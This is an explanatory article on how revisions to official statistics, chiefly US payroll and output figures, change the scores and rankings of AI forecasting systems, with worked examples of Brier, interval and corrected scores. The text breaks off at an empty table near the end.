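# Scoring AI forecasting systems when the ground truth is later revised

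## Why the answer to a forecasting question can change after it is scored

Testers usually grade an AI forecaster by comparing the probabilities it stated with what happened afterwards. In many tests, the outcome is a number that a statistical office or research group publishes, such as the jobs employers added last month, the inflation rate, the deaths in a war, or hospital admissions for influenza. Publishers often release these numbers early, from incomplete reports, and correct them later, so a forecast that was right according to the first figure can be wrong according to the corrected one.

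The 3 July issue of *The Employment Situation* (2025), published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported that the US gained 147,000 jobs in June 2025. This figure covers nonfarm payrolls, meaning employees of businesses and government agencies outside farming. On 1 August the bureau revised the gain down to 14,000.

Suppose a tester asked in late June, "Will June growth exceed 100,000?" and an AI forecaster answered 80% yes. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The answer is yes on the July figure, which gives a very good score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The answer is no on the August figure, which gives (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A forecaster that answered 20% would have scored 0.64 on the July figure and 0.04 on the August figure.

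The official release of 5 September 2025, quoted in Calculated Risk's *August Employment Report* (2025), revised the June job gain again, to a loss of 13,000. In February 2026 the estimated loss for June grew to 20,000, according to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026). The figures for neighbouring months also changed.

Monthly change in US payrolls, in thousands of jobs, as BLS reported it on four dates:

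| Month | 3 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 11 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 144 | 19 | 19 | 13 |
| June 2025 | 147 | 14 | −13 | −20 |
| July 2025 | – | 73 | 79 | 64 |
| August 2025 | – | – | 22 | −70 |

The table also shows that a question's wording determines when a revision changes its answer. The answer to "Did June growth exceed 100,000?" changed in August, while the answer to "Did payrolls grow at all in June?" stayed yes through August and changed to no in September.

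### The terms

Each column of the table is a *vintage*, a data series exactly as it stood on a given date. Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, arranges whole archives this way, with a column for each date on which someone could have looked up the numbers. Each row is a reference period, the month its figures describe. The *first release* is the first figure officially published for a reference period, which for June 2025 is 147,000. A *mature value* is the official figure a fixed time after the first release. With a wait of 180 days, June's mature value is −13,000, the figure in force on 30 December 2025. Six weeks later, the figure for June was −20,000. A mature value is therefore also a convention, and an evaluator has to choose the wait before seeing the numbers.

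*Resolution* is the official decision on how a question turned out. For example, a forecasting website resolves the June question by closing it as "yes" on 3 July. The *resolution rule* is the stated source, date and vintage used for that decision, such as "the first figure in BLS's monthly report". A *flip* is a yes/no question whose answer differs between two vintages.

Forecasters often give ranges instead of one probability, and the usual measure for these is the *weighted interval score* (WIS), where again lower is better. The penalty for a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α is its width, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses it. The WIS is half the error of the middle forecast plus α/2 times each range's penalty, all divided by the number of ranges plus one half. If a forecaster gave 130,000 jobs as the middle forecast for June and 90,000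 to 170,000 as an 80% range (α = 0.2), the WIS, in thousands of jobs, is 11 on the first release and about 95 on the August figure.

*Skill* is how much better a forecaster scores than a stated baseline. A common formula is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. Against a baseline that always answers 50%, the 80% forecast has a skill of 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84 in July and 1 − 0.64/0.25 = −1.56 in August.

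### How a payroll figure is made and remade

The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) describes how BLS builds the count from a survey of about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. Each month BLS asks these employers how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th. It uses only employers that have answered two months in a row, so that it can measure the change from one month to the next. The first estimate uses replies that arrive by the last Friday of the month, after only 10 to 16 days of collection, and BLS usually publishes it on the first Friday of the following month.

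Many employers reply to the survey late. In 2024 about 60% of active participants replied in time for the first estimate, 89% in time for the second a month later, and just under 91% in time for the third. BLS recalculates the count each time to include the new replies, and also re-estimates the seasonal factors that remove the regular yearly pattern of hiring. Most of the new information arrives in the month after the first estimate, which fits the June case, where the August cut was far larger than the September one.

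The Congressional Research Service attributes nearly half of the May and June revisions to government employers, which often report late, and mostly to schools and universities. The BLS reports support this for June. The agency's estimate of that month's growth in government employment fell from 73,000 in the July report to 11,000 in the August report, and the difference of 62,000 is 47% of June's total cut.

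Revisions of this size are rare, but smaller ones are routine. Since 2003, the average gap between the first and third estimates, ignoring direction, has been 51,000 jobs. Upward and downward revisions nearly cancel, so the mean revision is +9,000. The largest revisions in each direction were −672,000 for March 2020 and +437,000 for November 2021, both during the pandemic. The June 2025 figure changed by 160,000 between its first and third estimates, about three times the average. For question writers, the average matters more than the extremes, because an answer is at real risk of flipping when the threshold is within about 50,000 jobs of the first estimate.

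For example, BLS first estimated job growth for September 2026 at 29,000, then raised it to 60,000 on 6 November (BLS, *The Employment Situation*, 2026) and cut it to 3,000 on 4 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000*, 2026). The answer to a question with a threshold of 50,000 would have gone from no to yes and back to no in two months. The December report also cut October's figure by 21,000, for a combined cut of 78,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026), and gave a first estimate for November of a loss of 6,000. In Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), Menzie Chinn thought it entirely possible that this loss would be revised to a gain, since the average absolute gap between first and third estimates in 2025 was 53,000.

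After the third estimate, the figure stays the same until the yearly *benchmark revision*, which corrects the survey to a much fuller count. Most of that count comes from the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers file, which cover about 97% of the jobs in the survey's scope (BLS, 2025). The agency fills in the remaining 3% from other sources and replaces the survey's March estimate with the resulting total for that month.

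For the months between the previous March benchmark and the new one, BLS assumes that the error built up at a steady rate, so it increases the correction by the same amount each month. For the nine months after the new benchmark, it applies the survey's month-to-month changes to the corrected level and re-estimates the jobs that new and closing businesses add or remove.

The benchmark revision for March 2025 was unusually large. In September 2025, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated the overcount at 911,000 jobs, or 0.6% of payroll employment. The agency named two likely main causes. Some businesses had reported more employees to the survey than to the tax system, and businesses that did not answer the survey had fewer employees in the tax records than those that did. The second cause may grow, because the share of selected employers who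 take part and answer fell from about 58% before 2020 to 43% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service does not attribute the monthly revisions to this decline but thinks it may matter more for the benchmarks.

BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (February 2026) put the final cut at 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years. The seasonally adjusted cut was 898,000. Spread evenly over twelve months, the unadjusted cut is about 72,000 jobs per month. BLS's estimate of job growth in 2025 fell from 584,000 to 181,000. Its estimate for January 2025 changed from a gain of 111,000 to a loss of 48,000, just over a year after it first published a figure for that month.

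June 2025 came after the March 2025 benchmark, so its job growth changed by only 7,000, but the March 2026 benchmark will cover it. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), the newest preliminary estimate, cuts March 2026 employment by 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%. If that holds, the straight-line method will lower June 2025 growth by roughly another 6,600 jobs, before any seasonal adjustment, when the final figure arrives in February 2027. BLS also re-estimates seasonal patterns for five years of data with every benchmark, so on its present schedule the June 2025 figure can change until early 2030.

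BLS does not change its official series when it announces a preliminary benchmark. From September 2025 to February 2026, the official job count was therefore about 900,000 higher than the agency's own best estimate, and a question that relied on "the official figure" in those months would have used the higher count. The benchmark is also an estimate. BLS describes the revision as the difference between two separately made counts, each with its own errors, so the last vintage is better evidence than the first but may still be wrong.

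### What AI forecasters are asked to predict

The simplest system tested is a language model that takes a question and outputs a probability. Agents add software that lets a language model search the news, download data and run calculations before it answers. Time-series models learn from large collections of numerical histories and predict how a given series will continue. More recently, AI systems have begun to write forecasting programs, testing many versions on past data and keeping the ones that score best.

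Testers mostly give these systems yes/no questions ("Will the unemployment rate for May exceed 4.2%?") or ask them for a number with ranges around it, as in forecasts of weekly hospital admissions or monthly conflict deaths. Some answers are unlikely to be revised, such as who won a match or a share's closing price. Among official statistics, the risk varies widely. Croushore notes in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (2008) that the seasonally unadjusted US consumer price index is not revised at all, whereas he found dramatic revisions to corporate profits in an earlier survey. The gap between the best AI forecasters and expert humans was narrow in 2026, so even a modest number of changed answers could affect a comparison between them.

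### Three places where a revision enters

Revisions can change the data that a forecaster works from. One simple rule predicts that next month's job growth will equal the average of the last three months. On 3 July 2025, the average for April to June was 150,000, so the rule predicted 150,000 for July. The first release for July was 73,000, so the error was 77,000. If the same rule is run a few weeks later on the August vintage of the data, as a backtest (a test in which a system "forecasts" a past period whose outcome is already known), the April to June average drops to 64,000 and the error shrinks to 9,000. The rule is no better than before. Its error shrank because it used revised May and June figures, which BLS published in the same report as the July figure and which nobody could have used in advance.

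For models that learn from data the effect goes deeper. Croushore works it out for an autoregression, a model that predicts the next value from a constant and a weighted sum of past values:

Yₜ = μ + φ₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + φₚYₜ₋ₚ

A later vintage changes the past values Y that go into the formula. It also changes the estimates of μ and the weights φ, since the modeller fits these to the same data. It may even change p, the number of past values the modeller includes. A language model can also take in revised figures from text written after the revision.

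Revisions can change the figure that an evaluator scores against, and they can continue for decades. According to the first release, US consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, grew by 0.8% in the second quarter of 1973. A month later the figure was revised to 0.4%. It first turned negative in July 1976 and was still changing in December 2003, when it reached −0.2%. The answer to a question about whether spending rose that quarter would have been yes for three years and no ever since. An evaluator can specify in the resolution rule which vintage of the data to use, but must still decide which vintage is best.

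Third, the meaning of the measure itself can change, and then a fixed date may not be enough. US output for the first quarter of 1947 was 306.4 billion dollars in the November 1965 vintage and 1,570.5 billion in the February 2004 vintage, mainly because statisticians had changed the base year whose prices they use. A threshold set in one base year's prices can't be applied to figures in another's.

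A change of method can be harder to spot than a change of scale. The US Commerce Department used to publish an index of leading indicators, which combined several series and was supposed to fall before a recession. A recession began in November 1973, but as late as September 1974 the index showed no sign of one. The department then changed how it built the index. In the December 1989 vintage, the values for those same months predict the recession well, so a tester with only that vintage would wrongly conclude that the index had predicted the recession at the time.

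## What a revision does to a score and to a ranking

When an evaluator replaces the first release with a later figure, only the outcome changes, so the evaluator can recalculate each forecaster's score directly. A ranking is less sensitive than a single score because the revision affects every competitor, and two competitors swap places only if one score changes enough more than the other to reverse the gap between them.

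### Yes/no questions

Let p be the probability a forecaster gave to yes. A flip from yes to no changes the Brier score by

p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

and a flip from no to yes changes it by 1 − 2p. For the 80% forecast on June 2025 payrolls the change is 0.6. A forecaster at 50% loses nothing in either direction, while one at 95% gains or loses 0.9. Some evaluators use the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. There the change for a flip from yes to no is ln p − ln(1 − p), which is 1.4 at 80% and 4.6 at 99%, and it has no upper limit.

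If two forecasters gave probabilities p₁ and p₂, a flip from yes to no changes the gap between their scores by (2p₁ − 1) − (2p₂ − 1) = 2(p₁ − p₂). If they gave the same probability, the gap stays the same, however much the flip worsens both scores.

Suppose forecaster 1 leads by an average of 0.005 over 200 questions, or 1.0 in total. On one question it gave yes an 80% chance and its rival gave 55%. If the answer is revised from yes to no, the lead shrinks by 0.5. A second such revision ties the scores and a third reverses the order, so revising 1.5% of the questions is enough. Revisions from no to yes on similar questions would have lengthened the lead instead. The number of revisions therefore matters less than whether they mostly hurt the same forecaster.

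### Numerical forecasts

Let A be the first release, D the revision, and A + D the later figure. Two forecasters predicted f₁ and f₂, and the evaluator uses squared error. Expanding the squares gives

(A + D − f₁)² − (A + D − f₂)² = (A − f₁)² − (A − f₂)² − 2D(f₁ − f₂)

When a revision changes the outcome by D, the squared errors of forecasts f₁ and f₂ both include a D² term, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The gap in mean squared error (f₁'s minus f₂'s) therefore changes by −2E[D(f₁ − f₂)], where E is the average over questions.

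Suppose forecaster 1 predicted a gain of 120,000 jobs for June 2025 and forecaster 2 predicted 60,000. The table gives squared errors, with jobs counted in thousands, and a negative gap means forecaster 1 is ahead.

| Date of figure | June job change (thousands) | Squared error of 120 | Squared error of 60 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2025 | 147 | 729 | 7,569 | −6,840 |
| 1 August 2025 | 14 | 11,236 | 2,116 | 9,120 |
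| 5 September 2025 | −13 | 17,689 | 5,329 | 12,360 |
| 11 February 2026 | −20 | 19,600 | 6,400 | 13,200 |

Between July and August the official figure was revised by −133 thousand, and the forecasts differed by 60 thousand, so the formula gives −2 × (−133) × 60 = 15,960, which is the change from −6,840 to 9,120. With a single month, the ranking depends only on whether the official figure is above or below 90,000, the midpoint of the two forecasts.

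Over many months the products D(f₁ − f₂) can cancel. Their average is the covariance of the revision with the disagreement, plus the average revision times the average disagreement. The second term matters when one forecaster is usually higher than the other and revisions tend to go in one direction. With the average payroll revision of +9,000, a forecaster who is always 60,000 above its rival improves its mean squared error relative to the rival by only about 1,080, measured in thousands of jobs squared. The benchmark published in February 2026 lowered job growth in 2025 by 403,000, or about 34,000 a month, and would have worsened the same forecaster's relative score by about 4,030.

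If neither forecaster is habitually higher, a revision changes their ranking in expectation only if the difference between their forecasts is correlated with the revision. This can happen when one of them has seen the revised data. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) compares the ensemble forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which used the data available at the time, with forecasts that a Google team produced later from consolidated data. The two sets of forecasts start from different numbers wherever the data were revised, so they differ most where the revision was largest. Where the last data point later changed by a quarter or more, Google's WIS was 31% lower than the CDC's, its largest relative advantage in any part of the sample.

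### News and noise

Whether honest forecasters' disagreements can correlate with a revision depends on where the revision comes from. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) describes two extremes. In one, the first release is the later figure plus measurement error, and the revision removes that *noise*. In the other, the first release is the best forecast of the later figure given everything known at the time, so the revision adds *news* that nobody could have predicted.

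The two kinds leave different traces in a series of past revisions. Under noise, the revision is correlated with the first release, since an unusually high first figure probably contains a positive error, but not with the later figure. Under news it is the other way round. There is also a test on spread. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, uses the identity

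Var(later) = Var(first) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(first, D)

If revisions are news, the covariance between the first release and the revision D is zero, so the later figures vary more than the first releases. If revisions are noise, that covariance is −Var(D), so the later figures vary less.

Mankiw and Shapiro applied both tests to the growth of US gross national product over 29 quarters, from late 1975 to 1982. The spread of the growth rates widened with successive estimates. The revisions were uncorrelated with the earlier estimates but strongly correlated with the later ones, as expected if the revisions were news. Interest rates and stock returns did not predict the revisions either. However, one minor revision, between the estimates 45 and 75 days after the quarter, was predictable, and Mankiw and Shapiro warned that the tests have little power with so small a sample.

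The test is easy to run by hand on the first and third payroll estimates for April to December 2012, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists in *Revisions to jobs numbers*. The standard deviation is 37,000 jobs for the first estimates and 70,000 for the third. The revisions have a correlation of about 0.1 with the first estimates and 0.85 with the third. They look like news rather than noise, although nine months of data is weak evidence.

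A revision that is news does not change the expected ranking of two forecasts by squared error. The revision D is uncorrelated with everything known when the first release came out, including both forecasts, so E[D(f₁ − f₂)] is zero. The best point forecast of the first release is also the best point forecast of the later figure.

Noise in the first release can make the best forecast of that release differ from the best forecast of the later figure, but only if some of the noise is predictable. Suppose first releases run 20,000 jobs too high in some months and 20,000 too low in others, in a pattern that a careful forecaster can learn. Forecaster 1 predicts the first release, error included, and forecaster 2 predicts the later figure. They are otherwise equally good. With jobs counted in thousands, forecaster 1's mean squared error is then 400 lower than forecaster 2's on the first release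 and 400 higher on the later figure. Which forecaster ranks higher depends on which figure the resolution rule uses.

Whether revisions are news or noise matters more for a question asked after the first release, such as what the revised June figure will be next February. If they are news, the best forecast is the first release itself. If they are noise, the best forecast lies between the first release and the series' usual level, and is halfway between them when the first release's error varies as much as the true figure does.

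Ranges and probabilities need adjusting under either kind of revision. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, writes the later figure as the forecast plus the error on the first release plus the revision, so its uncertainty depends on how the error and the revision are related. In one of Kuang's examples, both have a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst forecasts that inflation will slow by 2.4. If the error and the revision are independent, the probability that the later figure also shows a slowdown is about 96%. If revisions tend to enlarge the initial surprise, it is just under 90%. With no assumption about how they are related, the analyst can be sure only that it is at least 77%. A forecaster who is well calibrated on first releases can therefore be overconfident on later figures.

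### Which scores keep the true ranking

The D² term cancelled above because squared error has a special form, which most scores lack. Patton worked this out for forecasts of how variable a share's return will be (*Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, 2007; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2011). Nobody can observe that variance directly, so evaluators score against a stand-in such as the day's squared return, which is very noisy but correct on average. Patton called a score *robust* if it ranks any two forecasts the same way with such a stand-in as with the truth.

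Of nine scores in common use, only squared error and one called QLIKE passed, and the other seven reward the wrong forecast. For example, if returns follow a normal distribution, comparing the absolute return with the square root of the forecast variance favors a forecast of only 64% of the true variance. Across the nine scores, the winning forecast ranges from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it. Better measurement shrinks the problem: when Patton built the stand-in for the true variance from 78 five-minute returns a day, the 64% rose to 99%.

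Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, generalised the result. If a score is linear in the outcome, apart from a term that is the same for every forecaster, then an error in the outcome that averages zero, whatever the forecasters knew, does not change the expected gap between their scores. Squared error qualifies because (Y − x)² = Y² − 2Yx + x², where Y² is the same for every forecaster and −2Yx is linear in Y. Scores of this form assess forecasts of the average, and Hoga and Dimitriadis proved that no other kind of forecast has this protection. Absolute error and the scores for quantiles (the values that the outcome stays below with a stated probability) do not have it. In one of their simulations, two forecasts tied on absolute error against the truth, but one scored slightly better against the noisy outcome. The test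 detected this false difference more reliably in larger samples.

This bears directly on AI forecasters, since the WIS is made up of absolute errors and quantile scores. Suppose two forecasters give the same middle forecast, the later figure varies around it with a standard deviation of 1, and the first release adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Forecaster 1 gives the 80% range that fits the later figure, ±1.28, and forecaster 2 gives the 80% range that fits the first release, ±1.81. On the later figure, their expected range penalties are 3.51 and 3.90, so forecaster 1 scores better. On the first release, they are 5.37 and 4.96, so forecaster 2 scores better. The error in the first release reverses the ranking even though it averages zero and no one could have predicted it.

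With squared error, a noisy outcome leaves the expected gap between forecasters' scores unchanged but, as Patton notes, makes the scores themselves worse. Skill relative to a baseline therefore falls. If a forecaster's mean squared error is 2,500 and the baseline's is 6,400, skill is 0.61. Noise that adds 4,000 to both leaves the gap at 3,900 but cuts skill to 0.38.

Scoring against a first release also makes it harder to tell forecasters apart. Hoga and Dimitriadis compared forecasts of US output growth made one, two and four quarters ahead, where the later forecast should be better, and scored them against several vintages of the data. In all 12 comparisons, the most recent vintage gave stronger statistical evidence for the later forecast than the first release did. The finding depends on the revisions being unpredictable. To check this, they tested whether the differences between their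 growth measures were predictable, and found evidence that they were at the 5% level in only 2 of 75 tests, fewer than expected by chance.

### Random flips

The Brier score is a squared error, so it is protected only when the errors in the answers average zero. Errors in yes/no answers rarely do, because a true yes can only become a no. If 90% of questions are truly yes and a random 10% of all answers flip, 9% of the questions go from yes to no and only 1% go from no to yes, so the published share of yes is 82%.

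To see the cost, let q be the true probability of yes and e the chance that the published answer is the wrong one, regardless of what the true answer is. The published answer is yes with probability

q′ = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, so that q′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(q − ½)

Flips pull every probability towards one half. A forecaster who states p has an expected Brier score of (p − q′)² + q′(1 − q′) against the published answer. The always-50% baseline scores 0.25. It is simplest here to measure skill as the difference between the two, which works out as

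skill = (q′ − ½)² − (p − q′)²

Without flips, a forecaster calibrated to the truth (p = q) has a skill of (q − ½)². With flips, the first term shrinks to (1 − 2e)²(q − ½)² and the second becomes 4e²(q − ½)². The difference is (1 − 4e)(q − ½)², so the forecaster keeps a share 1 − 4e of its skill. For a forecaster calibrated to the published answer (p = q′), the second term is zero and the share is (1 − 2e)².

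With e = 0.1 and q = 0.9, true skill is 0.4² = 0.160. The forecaster calibrated to the truth scores 0.6 × 0.160 = 0.096, and the one that forecasts 82% to match the published answers scores 0.64 × 0.160 = 0.102. Dividing by the baseline's 0.25 gives skill ratios of 0.64, 0.38 and 0.41, respectively.

Mistaken resolutions have the same effect as random revisions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates its automated resolver's error rate at 4.9%, based on 4 mistakes in a manual check of 100 questions. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-4o correctly answered 89.3% of questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and that answers people proposed to UMA, the system that settles such questions, were 98.2% accurate. If those errors fell at random, the shares of skill kept would be as follows.

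| Who decides the answer | Error rate e | Share kept, forecasting the truth | Share kept, forecasting the published answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People proposing answers to UMA | 1.8% | 93% | 93% |
| Automated resolver | 4.9% | 80% | 81% |
| Worked example | 10% | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 57% | 62% |
| Hypothetical | 25% | 0% | 25% |

The last two columns always differ by 4e², which is negligible until errors are common, but the loss of skill becomes large at much lower error rates.

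Flips can also reverse a ranking. With the same numbers, suppose forecaster 1 states the true 90% and forecaster 2 states 80%. Scored on the truth, forecaster 1 is better by 0.01. Scored on the published answers, it is worse by 0.006, because 80% is closer to 82%. Ferro (2017) raised this general problem for weather forecasts in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*. Proper scores, which give the best expected result for stating one's true belief, reward good forecasts of the observation and can rank a forecaster higher even if it is worse at predicting the truth. Ferro adds that they can hide real changes in performance when the quality of observations varies. If the flip rate rose from 5% to 10% between two years, the measured skill of a forecaster calibrated to the truth would fall from 80% to 60% of its actual skill, without it forecasting any worse.

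### Correcting the score

If the error rates are known, an evaluator can undo the bias. Ferro's error-corrected scores average out, over the possible errors, to the score that the truth would have given. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, give a formula with this property for yes/no questions. Write S(yes) and S(no) for the scores a forecast would get under each answer. With the same error rate e in both directions, the corrected score when the published answer is yes is

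[(1 − e) S(yes) − e S(no)] / (1 − 2e)

and the two scores swap places when it is no. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, take another route. They ask how likely each possible truth is, given the observation, and average the score over those truths. The table applies both methods to a 90% forecast that is correct, with a tenth of answers flipped.

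| Scoring method | Score if answer is yes | Score if answer is no | Expected score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| Published answer, uncorrected | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.154 | 0.094 |
| Liu and colleagues | −0.09 | 0.91 | 0.090 | 0.148 |
| Bessac and Naveau | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.090 | 0.022 |

Both corrections give the right score on average. The formula from Liu and colleagues needs only the error rates, but its variance is 2.6 times that of scoring on the truth, so an evaluator needs 2.6 times as many questions for the same precision. The method of Bessac and Naveau has the lowest variance because it uses outside knowledge. The evaluator must already know that 90% of such questions are truly yes, which is what the contestants in a forecasting contest disagree about. Borrowing the probability from one contestant would bias the contest in that contestant's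 favour.

Bessac and Naveau assumed in their simulations that this knowledge was available. They tested how well scores separate a perfect forecast from an imperfect one, using 1,000 noisy observations at a time. With the uncorrected score they rejected the perfect forecast too often, and the corrected score did about as well as scoring against the truth.

For numerical forecasts, whether correcting for observation error matters depends on the score. If the error has variance ω², Ferro's approach subtracts ω² from each squared error. This is the same for every forecaster, so the ranking by squared error does not change. For the logarithmic score of a normal forecast with variance σ², the approach subtracts ω²/(2σ²), which is larger for narrower distributions, so the ranking can change. Without the correction, the score penalises forecasters who gave narrower distributions more heavily for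 noise in the data.

With official statistics, an evaluator can often avoid much of this by waiting for the later figure, though the gain may be small. In slides on its revisions, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a standard error of 81,687 jobs for first payroll estimates and 72,680 for second ones, so the survey replies that arrive between the two reduce the standard error by only about a tenth.

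### Which questions flip, and how many at once

A single flip rate suits clerical mistakes better than revisions, because whether a revision flips a question depends on how far the first release landed from the threshold. If revisions are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance of a flip is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds that distance divided by σ. The average absolute payroll revision of 51,000 corresponds to a σ of about 64,000, which gives these chances.

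| Distance of first release from threshold (jobs) | Chance of a flip by the third estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 35% |
| 50,000 | 22% |
| 100,000 | 6% |
| 150,000 | 1% |

On 3 July 2025, the answer to whether June payroll growth exceeded 100,000 had about a 23% chance of flipping after revision. The answer to whether payrolls grew at all had about a 1% chance, and revisions flipped both. Real revisions produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution does, so the chances in the bottom rows of the table are probably too low.

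Question writers tend to put thresholds where the answer is uncertain, which is where revisions most often flip it. Suppose a threshold sits exactly at the middle forecast, the first release has a standard deviation of s around it, and the revision is independent news with a standard deviation of σ. The chance that the first and revised figures fall on different sides of the threshold is then arctan(σ/s)/π. This is 8% when σ is a quarter of s, 15% when it is half of s, and 25% when the two are equal.

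Flips near a threshold lower a forecaster's skill score less than random flips do, because more of them cancel out. If each question has a true probability of 90% and the first release adds noise half as large as the uncertainty about the later figure, the two figures give different answers on about 7% of questions. But the share of questions that resolve yes is only slightly lower on the first release, at 87% instead of 90%. A forecaster calibrated to the later figure has a skill of 0.139 when scored on the first release, compared with 0.160 when scored on the later figure. The formula for random flips would give 0.113.

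A benchmark revision is different because its flips all go one way. The benchmark for March 2024 cut employment by 598,000 jobs, according to the Congressional Research Service, or about 50,000 for each of the twelve months up to March if spread evenly. Every question on those months whose threshold lay less than about 50,000 below the published figure would flip from yes to no, and none would flip from no to yes. Each flip changes the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on that question by 2(p₁ − p₂), in favor of the one who gave the lower probability. If 10 of 100 questions flip and forecaster 1's probabilities on them were on average 10 percentage points higher, its mean Brier score worsens by 0.02 relative to its rival's, which is four times the lead in the earlier example.

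Such flips also carry less information than the same number of independent flips would. If n results have the same variance and any two have a correlation r, their average is only as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. For 100 questions with a correlation of 0.2 between flips, that is about 5 independent results. Asking about more thresholds for the same months adds almost no information, since one correction decides them all.

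An evaluator who treats the questions as independent will therefore report a margin of error that is too narrow. The usual remedy is to resample the results in blocks of time, which keeps questions that rise and fall together in the same block. Ahmed's evaluation code uses six-month blocks and includes advice to test other lengths. Six months is too short for payrolls, because one benchmark revision changes 21 months of figures together.

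## Which release to score against: evidence from economic forecasting

Economists have had to choose between releases for much longer than AI developers have. Anyone who grades a forecast of output growth must pick one release, or vintage, as the outcome, which economists call the *actual*. In his 2008 survey, Croushore notes that most evaluators used the latest figure because it was convenient. He started an archive of older vintages after a researcher claimed that a new model could beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run since 1990. The model had used revised data that the economists in the poll had never seen.

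*A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) describes the archive, which holds the main US series, including output, prices, unemployment and the money supply, as they stood on the 15th day of the middle month of each quarter from November 1965 onwards. That is roughly when the economists in the poll make their forecasts. Student interns typed in most of the figures from old publications. Finding out when the figures were released was harder, because a publication that described a revision did not always give the release date.

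With such an archive, an evaluator can score one forecast against any vintage. *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Stark and Croushore, 2001) traces US output growth for the first quarter of 1977 through its revisions, showing how much the figure can differ between the vintages evaluators usually choose.

| Actual | Which figure it is | Growth in the first quarter of 1977 (annual rate) |
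|---|---|---|
| First release | The first official figure | 5.2% (May 1977) |
| Value a fixed time later | Here, the figure 15 months later | 7.3% (August 1978) |
| Last value before a benchmark revision | The last figure under the old definitions | 8.9% (August 1979) |
| Latest available | The figure in force when the evaluator runs the test | 5.0% (May 2000) |

A question asking whether output grew by more than 7% would resolve to no on the first release and the latest figure, and to yes on the other two. After 23 years the estimate was back within 0.2 points of the first release, so waiting longer does not always bring a figure closer to its eventual value.

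In a benchmark revision, which happens about every five years, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revises the whole history of the national accounts and often changes definitions and methods. Croushore (2025), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, argues that it is fairer to compare a forecast with the last value before such a revision, which still follows the old method, because a forecaster in 1994 was not predicting output as BEA would define it from 1996. The drawback is that the time allowed for revisions varies. By Croushore's dates, output for the last quarter of 1975 gets nearly five years of revisions before the 1980 benchmark, but output for the third quarter of 1980 gets one month.

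### How much the choice changes measured accuracy

Stark and Croushore tested this with a simple autoregression that predicts growth from its last four values. For each quarter from late 1965 to 1999, they estimated the model on the data vintage a forecaster would have had and forecast the next four quarters. Then they scored the same forecasts against three different actuals. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) in percentage points.

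| Actual | Output growth, next quarter | Output growth, average of next four quarters | Inflation, next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the forecast period | 3.64 | 2.67 | 1.68 |
| Last value before a benchmark revision | 3.61 | 2.80 | 1.73 |
| Latest available (August 1999) | 3.59 | 2.38 | 1.54 |

The choice of release hardly affects the RMSE for output growth one quarter ahead. For the yearly average, the RMSE is 18% higher on the pre-benchmark figures than on the latest ones, although some of that gap arises because the pre-benchmark comparison covers 112 forecasts instead of 132. The average error, which measures bias, is more sensitive to the choice. For output growth one quarter ahead, it is −0.23 points on the latest figures and −0.47 on the figures published a year after the forecast period, so the same forecasts look about twice as over-optimistic on the earlier figures.

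The choice of release matters more over five years. For 1970 to 1974, the same 20 forecasts of average growth over the next year have an RMSE of 2.91 against the latest figures, 3.62 against the pre-benchmark figures and 3.68 against the figures from a year after the forecast period. With so few quarters, one large revision can move the result. Suppose a forecaster had predicted 3% growth for the first quarter of 1977. Replacing the first release with the pre-benchmark figure raises that quarter's squared error from about 5 to 35. That would raise an RMSE of 4.5 over 20 quarters to about 4.66, but an RMSE of 3.6 over 135 quarters to only 3.63.

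Short test periods are common because a developer needs most of the history to estimate a model, which leaves little to test it on. Stark and Croushore cite two well-known evaluations that covered about five years each. An AI forecaster tested only on events after its training data ends usually has a much shorter record.

Stark and Croushore reran the autoregression on the August 1999 vintage to see how revised input data affects the score. The results below are RMSEs for output growth against the latest figures.

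| Period | One quarter ahead, data of the time | One quarter ahead, revised data | Four quarters ahead, data of the time | Four quarters ahead, revised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
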